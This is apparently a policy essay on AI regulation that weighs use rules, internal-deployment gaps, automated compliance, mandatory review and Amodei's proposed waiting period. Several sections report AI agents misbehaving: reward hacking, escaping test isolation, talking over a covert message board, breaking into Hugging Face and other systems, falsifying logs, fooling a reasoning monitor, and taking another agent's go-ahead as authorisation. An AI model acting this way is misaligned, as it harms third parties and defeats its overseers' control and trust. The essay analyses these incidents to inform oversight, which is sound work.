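If Stoica is right that clear rules can increase adoption, *d* could be negative, meaning the developer would gain income from the uses a rule covers. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) predicts that a clearer path to complying with the AI Act would make the law easier to implement and foster innovation. It also predicts that the Act will reduce Europe's dependence on American technology, but only if governments also reform capital markets.

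There is better evidence that regulation changes spending inside companies. Several studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that staff use existing and expected laws to persuade managers to fund responsible-AI work, such as checking systems for bias. This works especially well in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments. The extra money might come from the research budget, which could slow capability development slightly. It might also pay for testing that makes a product reliable enough to sell. The studies don't show which happens more often.

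SB 947 seems unlikely to increase trust much, because dismissed employees don't choose the software and employers still don't know what "primarily relies" means. Colorado's more detailed rules could give buyers more certainty if the state adopts and enforces them. For now, uncertainty over the court order probably cancels much of that benefit.

### Can AI do the compliance work?

Even if compliance is expensive today, AI may make it cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier call this automated compliance. They expect AI agents to test other AI systems, monitor for incidents, write transparency reports, follow changes in the law and train employees. The two generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but both think cheaper compliance would ease the tradeoff between safety and innovation.

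Some compliance costs would remain after automation. An AI agent can't guard a data centre in person or shorten a fixed waiting period, such as a required six-month wait before releasing a model's weights. It also can't supply human input where the law requires it. The legal scholar Paul Ohm expects automation to bring compliance costs close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier expect the remaining costs to be larger.

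Traceability rules are therefore much better suited to automation than mandatory review. Suppose a rule requires an employer to spend $60,000 a year on records and notices and $40,000 on human reviewers. If AI cuts the cost of records and notices by 90%, the total falls from $100,000 to $46,000, of which $40,000 is for reviewers. If the number of decisions then doubles, the reviewers cost $80,000. AI could save them time by preparing the files, though Colorado's proposed rules seem to restrict this.

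O'Keefe and Frazier also propose an *automatability trigger*, a clause that delays a rule until software can handle most of the compliance work. Their example is a law on exporting models that could help people engineer pathogens. The law would take effect a month after an official found that an automated test could identify the covered models. The test could wrongly include no more than 1% of models and wrongly exclude no more than 1%. It could cost no more than $10,000 per model and would have to be available to every regulated firm on fair terms.

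A trigger like this could work for logs or labels. It makes little sense for human review, since a rule that took effect only once machines could do the human's part would never begin. The trigger could also delay protection too long, because dangerous capabilities may arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge this, and add that it would be hard to measure how much an automated tool saves.

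Some compliance spending may also become revenue for AI companies, if employers buy AI to keep records and prepare reports. O'Keefe and Frazier expect triggers to encourage such products by creating the prospect of a market for them. Under a traceability rule, this revenue could offset part of the income AI companies lose from covered uses.

### Why fast progress so far proves little

AI capabilities have advanced quickly while legislators have been writing use rules, but this is weak evidence that the rules don't slow development, because many of the strictest duties don't start until 2027 or later. Companies may already have lost customers who were preparing for the law, but any losses from being required to appoint a reviewer can't occur until that requirement starts.

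The GDPR was adopted in 2016 and took effect in 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that it had considerably smaller effects on investment between those dates than afterwards. If AI laws follow the same pattern, most of their costs will appear from 2027 onwards. The GDPR's Article 22 has applied throughout the recent growth of AI, but it is a poor test of stricter rules because it applies only in narrow circumstances.

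When SB 947 begins, researchers could measure *d* by comparing spending on dismissal software in California with spending in a state that has no such law, before and after July 2027. They could also check whether spending on uncovered tools changed in the same way. The comparison would understate the effect if national employers adopted California's procedure everywhere. Developers would also need to disclose how much of their income comes from covered uses, because without *s*, researchers could infer little about AI research from even a large fall in sales of dismissal software.

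## Which harms do use rules fail to reach?

Narrow use rules probably place little burden on AI developers, partly because they leave so many harms unaddressed. They do almost nothing about people who ignore the law and run a model privately. They can't remove a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training, and they generally don't cover what a developer's own systems do before any customer is involved. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. None of the five sets of rules described earlier would have required anyone to check what the agents were doing.

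| Where the harm starts | Example | What a duty on deployers can do | Who else could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use by an organisation | Software wrongly flags protected leave | Make someone check before the dismissal | The software's developer |
| Private use of an open-weight model | A fraudster writes fake invoices on his laptop | Almost nothing | The developer, but only before it releases the model |
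| Training | A model learns to cheat on difficult tasks | Limit the damage, but not remove the tendency | The developer |
| Testing and internal use | Agents under test attack another company | Nothing, unless the law treats the developer as a deployer | The developer and its testing partners |

### People who ignore the rules

Suppose a fraudster downloads an open-weight model and has it write fake invoices in the names of real suppliers. A human-review rule wouldn't help, because he already reads each invoice before he sends it. A traceability rule would depend on him keeping evidence against himself. If he used a closed model, which runs on its developer's servers, the developer could log his requests, refuse them or close his account, but nobody has that control over a copy on his laptop.

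Open weights matter much less when the user is an ordinary organisation. A Californian employer has the same duties under SB 947 whether it runs an open-weight model itself or rents a closed one. It also has an address, a payroll and employees who may complain. Proposition (A) is therefore more plausible for harms that employers, banks and insurers cause by carelessness than for deliberate crime.

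The size of this gap depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many models from outside the company, including open-source ones, will "soon" have capabilities comparable to those of the OpenAI models in the July break-in. The prediction is vague, and OpenAI has some interest in presenting open models as a threat because it competes with their developers. But the prediction is about the ability to attack computer systems, which is more relevant here than a gap in average test scores.

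The lag between closed and open-weight models is roughly how long checks on a closed model can hold back a determined criminal. If open-weight models were nine months behind, software companies would have nine months to fix the weaknesses a new closed model could find. After that, criminals could use an open-weight model to look for the same weaknesses without any developer watching. A rule on development could stop a company from releasing the weights, but it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded, and one country's rule wouldn't bind developers elsewhere.

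### Dangers that form in training

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect any dangerous tendencies to form in training, when they say a model is also hardest to assess. Some early experiments suggested that a model might deceive its developers to keep its original goals, but researchers disagreed about whether models would do this outside the laboratory. The incidents of 2026 provided more direct evidence about *reward hacking*, a more mundane tendency in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended.

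After the July break-in, OpenAI examined a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. As the run went on, agents more often searched for hidden files and test code, probed the limits of their tools, and shared data with one another when they were supposed to work alone. The training process rewarded some of this cheating, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to try similar methods later.

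Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model in 80 real training environments (settings in which a model practises tasks) that allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy an automated grader. The same model without this extra training misbehaved less, so the faulty environments probably caused much of the difference. The experiment likely exaggerates the effect of ordinary training, because every environment in it was faulty. When Anthropic checked the environments it was using, it flagged just over a tenth of them for various problems.

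A customer's reviewer has little chance of discovering such a tendency. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one task out of 100,000. A firm that gives it 10,000 tasks a year has about a 10% chance of seeing a case that year, and might dismiss it as a one-off error. If all customers together give the model a billion tasks, there will be about 10,000 cases. Incident reports from many firms could therefore alert the developer, but only the developer could retrain the model.

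Developers miss these tendencies too. According to a later Anthropic assessment, the company's pre-release checks did not show how badly its models could behave. Its reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments, which kept those environments in use longer. But a developer can at least fix the problems it notices. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in its Mythos Preview model, discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

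The conditions of use still affect how much damage a badly trained model does. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during a hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI measured this itself, using a test it created after the incident. If the result is even roughly right, a law requiring such protections wherever agents have access to tools could prevent a lot of harm without regulating training.

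### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software weaknesses, without all the safeguards on its public products. The main model was for internal research only. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and get online. Between July 11 and July 13, they carried out a large-scale intrusion into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website.

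Wijk and Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat, and they seem to have attacked mainly to find clues about how the automated scorer worked. According to OpenAI, this did not raise their scores, because its scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

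Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging platform. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset. They broke into a customer's application on Modal, another AI cloud platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data. Soon after the disclosure, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

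Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company disclosed its role two days later. OpenAI could have acted much sooner. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the board.

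Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they had only six days on its premises. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse the records. Their counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than their account of the agents' motives, which depends more on that model's summaries.

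### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The later assessment added a fourth incident. In all four, Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in a partner's test environment had left it online.

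- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
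- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026, after it was unable to abort its task.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August. The Office of Rep. Casar wrote to the company that nothing in its earlier response suggested its own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic started searching only after a rival's disclosure, which is a good argument for requiring companies to share reports of serious incidents.

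Anthropic first described the three cases as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but later decided that this was too generous. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Properly isolated tests would probably have prevented all four break-ins, but they wouldn't have removed either tendency from the models.

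### Gaps in the law on internal use

The July incident fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that these include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, but only if the deception demonstrates a "materially increased catastrophic risk". According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators also narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. A developer may therefore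 have no duty to report a break-in that injures nobody, even if it reveals a serious danger. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, which was vetoed, would have covered the incident, though he is not a neutral judge of his own bill.

Other laws have similar gaps. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models, and a proposed federal bill, as they stood in January 2026. They found that under all four, a developer's internal use of AI could escape the oversight legislators intended.

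One reason is unclear wording. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. The federal bill would ban developers from deploying a system without complying, but the ban would not apply while the developer kept the system in-house. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls the EU Act's coverage of internal deployment an open question. Kwon and Casper think the Act probably covers most operational uses, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its "own use".

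The timing of reports is another weakness. Large developers must send California and New York confidential summaries of internal risks every quarter, but they decide which changes to a model require an earlier disclosure. At OpenAI, 68 days passed between an agent's first note on the message board and the alert that led to the discovery, a period that could fall entirely between two quarterly reports.

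Regulators also can't ask about a system they don't know exists. Users complain about public products and researchers test them, but people outside the developer may see no sign of an internal system until something goes wrong. New York requires developers to register but not to list their internal systems. Both states receive summaries instead of the underlying test results. In the EU, the most detailed reports are due only when a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the July attack.

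Kwon and Casper mostly analyze the legal texts, which courts could interpret more broadly. They accept that a wide definition of internal deployment could burden ordinary research, and that developers have legitimate trade secrets. They suggest, among other things, basing duties on what a system does, such as whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. The agents in the July tests would have met that description, whether OpenAI called the work research or deployment.

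### Would approval and logging have helped?

All these incidents were also uses of AI, because the agents had tools and acted on real computers. A duty to approve or log their actions could reasonably be called an interface-level rule. On this view, today's use rules failed to apply only because legislators wrote them for decisions about people. The companies' reports partly support this argument, but they suggest that neither simple record-keeping nor step-by-step approval would have been enough.

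OpenAI and Anthropic already kept extensive records but did not review them in time. OpenAI had automated monitors for its agents' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts afterwards, and says real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal its problem sooner. Requiring the two companies to keep logs would therefore have changed little, but requiring them to monitor those logs continuously might have prevented much of the damage.

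OpenAI's estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards, so they can't confirm the estimate. In Anthropic's tests of its new monitors, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Those that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also treated the model's claim that it was in a simulation as true.

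Logs were more useful for working out what had happened. Without them, Wijk and colleagues could not have traced the July attack, and Anthropic could not have found the January incident in August. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have been too short for the August discovery, even if it had applied. Agents also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, although only in small experiments. A useful logging rule for agents would therefore require a record that the agents can't alter.

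Requiring a person to approve every step would have been unworkable. The agents produced the 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and checking those alone would have taken almost 1,170 hours at one minute each. Approval at a few important points is more realistic, such as before agents get internet access or before a suspended test restarts. But OpenAI resumed its tests in early July after making repairs, without understanding what the agents had been doing. Whoever approves a restart needs that information.

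The approval must also come from a person with authority to give it. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. In its written reasoning, the first agent described the message as authorisation.

OpenAI has since adopted something close to mandatory review for emergencies. Automated monitors alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic's new system blocks a suspicious action during a test, ends the task and then alerts a person. These arrangements can handle large volumes, but they may not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

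A rule covering all agents with access to tools would also apply during development. OpenAI's agents first exchanged messages and got online during training runs in May, so a rule that covered only finished models would have applied too late. But covering training runs could delay them. OpenAI says its response to the incident, which included new controls and a pause in some training, came at significant cost and delayed frontier research. Broadening the rule therefore strengthens the case for proposition (A) but makes it harder to claim (B) as well.

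### Should development itself slow down?

Amodei argues that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly, because AI increasingly helps to build its own successors and because a more capable group of agents with the tendencies seen in July could do catastrophic damage. He worries that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures are best read as an informed guess, since he doesn't derive them from a measurement.

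Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of its employees, which Anthropic has committed to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe and let the evaluators confirm it. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the risks from such weak models. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce those risks.

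Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees have signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development. The signatories work close to the problem, and a slowdown would constrain their own company. But a leading developer could also benefit from an agreement that constrained its rivals, so their support doesn't show who would gain.

One objection is that other countries would carry on. Stoica made this argument about regulation in general, and the op-ed from Rep. Liccardo's office about China. Amodei partly concedes the point, saying that some of the steps may be much harder to achieve than others and that compliance abroad would be difficult to verify. An agreement among democracies might still be worthwhile if their lead is large enough, but its benefits would shrink as the lead shrank.

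Smaller firms have a different reason to worry. Perault warned that rules on development favour large companies that can afford the compliance work. If a team of outside evaluators cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.01% of the income of a developer earning $50 billion but a quarter of the income of one earning $20 million. Exempting small developers would solve that problem, but a speed limit that held every developer to the same rate of improvement would still keep the leading company ahead. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would not require frontier developers to sacrifice commercial advantage, but that probably won't reassure companies trying to overtake them.

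A limit that applied only to the leading developers would narrow their lead instead of entrenching it. If open-weight models were nine months behind and the leaders stood still for six months, the gap could shrink to three. That would be good for competition, but it would leave much less time to prepare before criminals could privately run models as capable as the best closed ones.

Slowing the development of new models need not stop anyone from using existing ones. A bank or hospital that has barely begun to use today's AI could keep finding uses for it while developers spent longer on the next model. Opponents therefore overstate the harm of a slowdown if they treat it as giving up all the benefits of AI. A slowdown could still be terrible for people who need a discovery that only a better model could make. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable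 a few years later.

Existing models can also cause harm during a slowdown. About 5% of the agents in the July attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, though OpenAI had switched off some of the model's safeguards for the test. Delaying the next model would not make GPT-5.6 Sol safer or help an employee whose manager approves a mistaken absence flag.

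## What happens when the regulated use is AI research itself?

AI developers use their own models to build the next ones, so a rule on how they use AI can also affect how fast they develop it, even if the legislature describes it only as a rule on use. If a laboratory takes a day to review training code that an AI system wrote, its next model may arrive a day later. A day spent reviewing a bank's loan decision delays the applicant but not the next AI model.

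Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, treats the use of AI in AI research as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other end is full *recursive self-improvement*, in which a model builds its successor, which builds another, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei says AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try. A legislature regulating only the dangerous end would have to decide where it begins, because writing code to filter data for the next model is also AI research.

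### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company accepted into its main systems in May 2026. OpenAI and Google have also reported that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). These figures cover only code, so they leave out much of the work of deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results.

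Anthropic's other measure covers research and development more broadly. By that measure, Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. So a person at least nominally approved all of that 26%. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require the person to understand what they approve.

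Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. The best outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

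The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Answers to the benchmark tasks are also easy to check, so progress on messier work may be slower. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

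So far AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers, who remain in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training. In informal polls, however, Anthropic employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey to judge the risk from automated research.

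The limits may not last. METR found no clear evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months, although it has little confidence in that conclusion. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One year of partly redacted data can't show that, but lawmakers would be unwise to assume that AI will remain an assistant.

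### What would mandatory review cost?

Suppose a law required a person to review all the research that AI does at a laboratory. Let *r* be the share of the original work time that review takes, and let *s* be the number of times faster AI does everything else. The overall speed-up is then

1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*)

For example, suppose a project used to take 100 days, including 20 days of review. If AI does the other 80 days' work ten times as fast, that work takes 8 days and the whole project takes 28, so it is about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the 20 days of review would remain, so the project could never be more than five times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

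| Review's share of the original time | AI does the rest 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

When legislators passed a review rule, it would probably seem to slow research only a little. If review still took 20% of the original time and AI doubled the speed of everything else, research would be 1.7 times as fast instead of twice as fast. But if AI made everything else ten times as fast, research would be only about 3.6 times as fast instead of ten times. Under the same rule, a laboratory could double its overall speed by doing everything else 2.7 times as fast. To double it again, it would have to do everything else 16 times as fast as it originally did.

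The formula also gives one possible explanation for the gap between Anthropic's staff polls and METR's estimate. If AI really made people 12 times as productive at the tasks they used it for, but research as a whole went only twice as fast, then about 45% of the original research time went to things AI did not speed up. These could include review and waiting for experiments to finish. The 45% is only an illustration, because the polls are unreliable.

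A laboratory could reduce the effect by hiring more reviewers or starting other projects while one waits for approval. It could then finish more projects as its staff grew, but each project would still take at least as long as its review. Review could also take longer than it used to, because reading unfamiliar code is often harder than reading a colleague's.

Anthropic has predicted that "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development" if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Laboratories can currently avoid this bottleneck by reviewing less. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying he barely looks at raw code anymore, and none of the review laws described earlier requires him to.

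Mandatory review of AI research therefore can't easily limit harm without slowing the research, because reviewers need time to find mistakes and prevent little harm if they approve everything at a glance. A traceability rule would slow research much less, but the July incidents showed that records prevent little unless someone monitors them.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei proposes a different restriction, a mandatory waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable frontier model, a company could not legally use it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep automated research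 from accelerating out of control and give people time to study each model before using it to build another.

The waiting period is one of five principles he wants in legislation. The others are risk assessments before training and internal use, testing by the government or licensed outsiders, evaluators who work inside the companies, and capability thresholds that a company could cross only if its safety measures had kept up. The government could block training and internal use as well as public release. These principles would address some gaps in today's laws on internal deployment.

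Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen this period over time. Alignment, safety and security work is exempt, so researchers can use the new model to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems on the first day.

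A 14-day wait doesn't delay research by 14 days, because researchers carry on with the previous model. If the new model makes research *u* times as fast as its predecessor does, then the work done during a wait of *w* days would have taken *w*/*u* days with the new model. The wait therefore costs

*w* × (1 − 1/*u*) days

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old one (*u*) | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
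|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

The middle row is probably too high for now. METR's doubling took about a year, during which Anthropic trained several models, so a single model is unlikely to have made research 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic's own wait may therefore delay its research by only two or three days per model. A company could reduce that delay further by saving its safety work for the 14 days when it can't use the new model for anything else. That might be a good result, since the company would use each new model for safety first.

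The delays add up if new models arrive quickly. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed three internal models between July and October. If a company finished one every 45 days, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers two models behind. If each model made research 10% faster than the last, the wait would lose them about 8 days of progress in every 45.

A waiting period would matter most if AI became able to build its successor within days. A company could then use a new model to help build the next one at most 26 times a year under a 14-day wait, six times under a 60-day wait and four times under a 90-day wait. Training currently takes too long for a company to reach the limit of 26. In this respect, the wait is better designed than mandatory review, because it slows research little while AI contributes little and becomes a strict limit only when research is almost fully automated.

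The proposal depends on what "significantly greater capabilities" means. If the law compared each model only with the one before it, a company could release ten small improvements instead of one large one and never have to wait. Legislators could prevent this by having the law compare each new model with the last one that completed a wait.

Capability research and safety research are also hard to separate. Suppose researchers use a new model to fix training environments that reward cheating. The next model may be safer because it cheats less, and more capable because it learns to do the tasks properly. A broad exemption for safety research would let much of the restricted work continue, while a narrow one would delay useful repairs like this one.

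Anthropic's other voluntary measures may slow it more than the 14 days. It has delayed the pretraining of its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article about Amodei's essay.

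### Is the wait too short?

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic will no longer be able to stop its AI from taking control after six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would delay that by at most 84 days. He calls this optimistic because it may take fewer than six generations and some progress would continue during each wait.

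The delay formula makes his point stronger. If each model made research 1.5 times as fast, six 14-day waits would delay the outcome by only 28 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 120 to 180 days, or by 360 to 540 days if research stopped completely during them. Only the last range comes near the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to do the same. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. In response to calls for a pause, Amodei argues that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI will have great benefits. He believes companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe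 otherwise. People who think continuing will probably lead to disaster won't be persuaded, because they disagree with his estimate of the danger and not just with the length of the wait.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes a similar view of Anthropic's general strategy of setting an example for its competitors. He calls the standard Anthropic sets "woefully inadequate", so he doubts that the example justifies racing to build more capable AI. But he agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter rules and that complying with a federal law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits.

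Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said the proposed waits were "too fast" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that Senator Sanders and Rep. Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

The right length for a waiting period depends partly on how long it takes to find a dangerous tendency. OpenAI's agents used their unauthorised message board for 68 days before the alert that led to its discovery. If a new model's problems were equally hard to notice, a 14-day wait would usually end too soon, and a 60-day wait might too. Even a 90-day wait would help only if people spent it testing the model, so the waiting period depends on Amodei's other principles.

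### Can anyone check it, and could it do harm?

Nobody outside Anthropic can currently confirm that it has kept to its 14 days. Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer, points out that the company alone decides what counts as capability research, and that the essay doesn't promise a log of which jobs used the new model. Outsiders can't confirm the six-week delay either, because they never saw the original schedule. The blog accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because it told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

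Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge whether work was aimed at safety or capabilities, and he argues that nobody should rely on companies to regulate themselves. A traceability rule could make the wait much easier to check. If every computing job recorded which model it used, who started it and why, an embedded evaluator could search for any use of the new model in the first 14 days and inspect a sample of the jobs that claimed an exemption. The evaluator would also have to check that the stated reasons were true.

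Other critics fear that the wider plan would do harm. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, says Amodei writes pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and keep others out. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) similarly suggests that the outside auditors would come from a movement with close ties to Anthropic. METR, for one, takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

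The criticism that rules protect large companies applies less to the waiting period than to the other principles. The wait would take a small developer's time rather than its money, and would apply only once the developer neared the frontier. It would mostly delay the leading companies, which makes the risk from foreign competition harder to dismiss. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. Two new models a year, each delayed by 20 to 30 days, would shorten that lead by 40 to 60 days annually unless Chinese developers also slowed down. Amodei wants stricter export controls to slow them.

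Anthropic's lobbying is a different reason for doubt. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, agrees with much of the essay but says the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted did not attempt what the essay describes. The October draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophic harm were imminent. Amodei has since said he will make his five principles one of his top priorities. As a simple test, Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill and ask Anthropic whether it supports it.

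### Auditing what researchers understand

A waiting period gives people time to understand a new model but doesn't require them to use that time. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which researchers must show an independent auditor that they understand the work their AI systems did.

One study argues that the amount of AI-written work will overwhelm reviewers long before any single piece becomes too difficult for an expert to review. It looked for signs of this in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the projects were producing more code while people were writing fewer review comments per line. The number of comments per line was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of automated agents.

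This is consistent with the rising workload at the software company described earlier, but it is indirect evidence about frontier laboratories. Comments per line can fall simply because the number of lines has risen. Open-source projects also rely partly on volunteers, whereas a laboratory can require its staff to review code.

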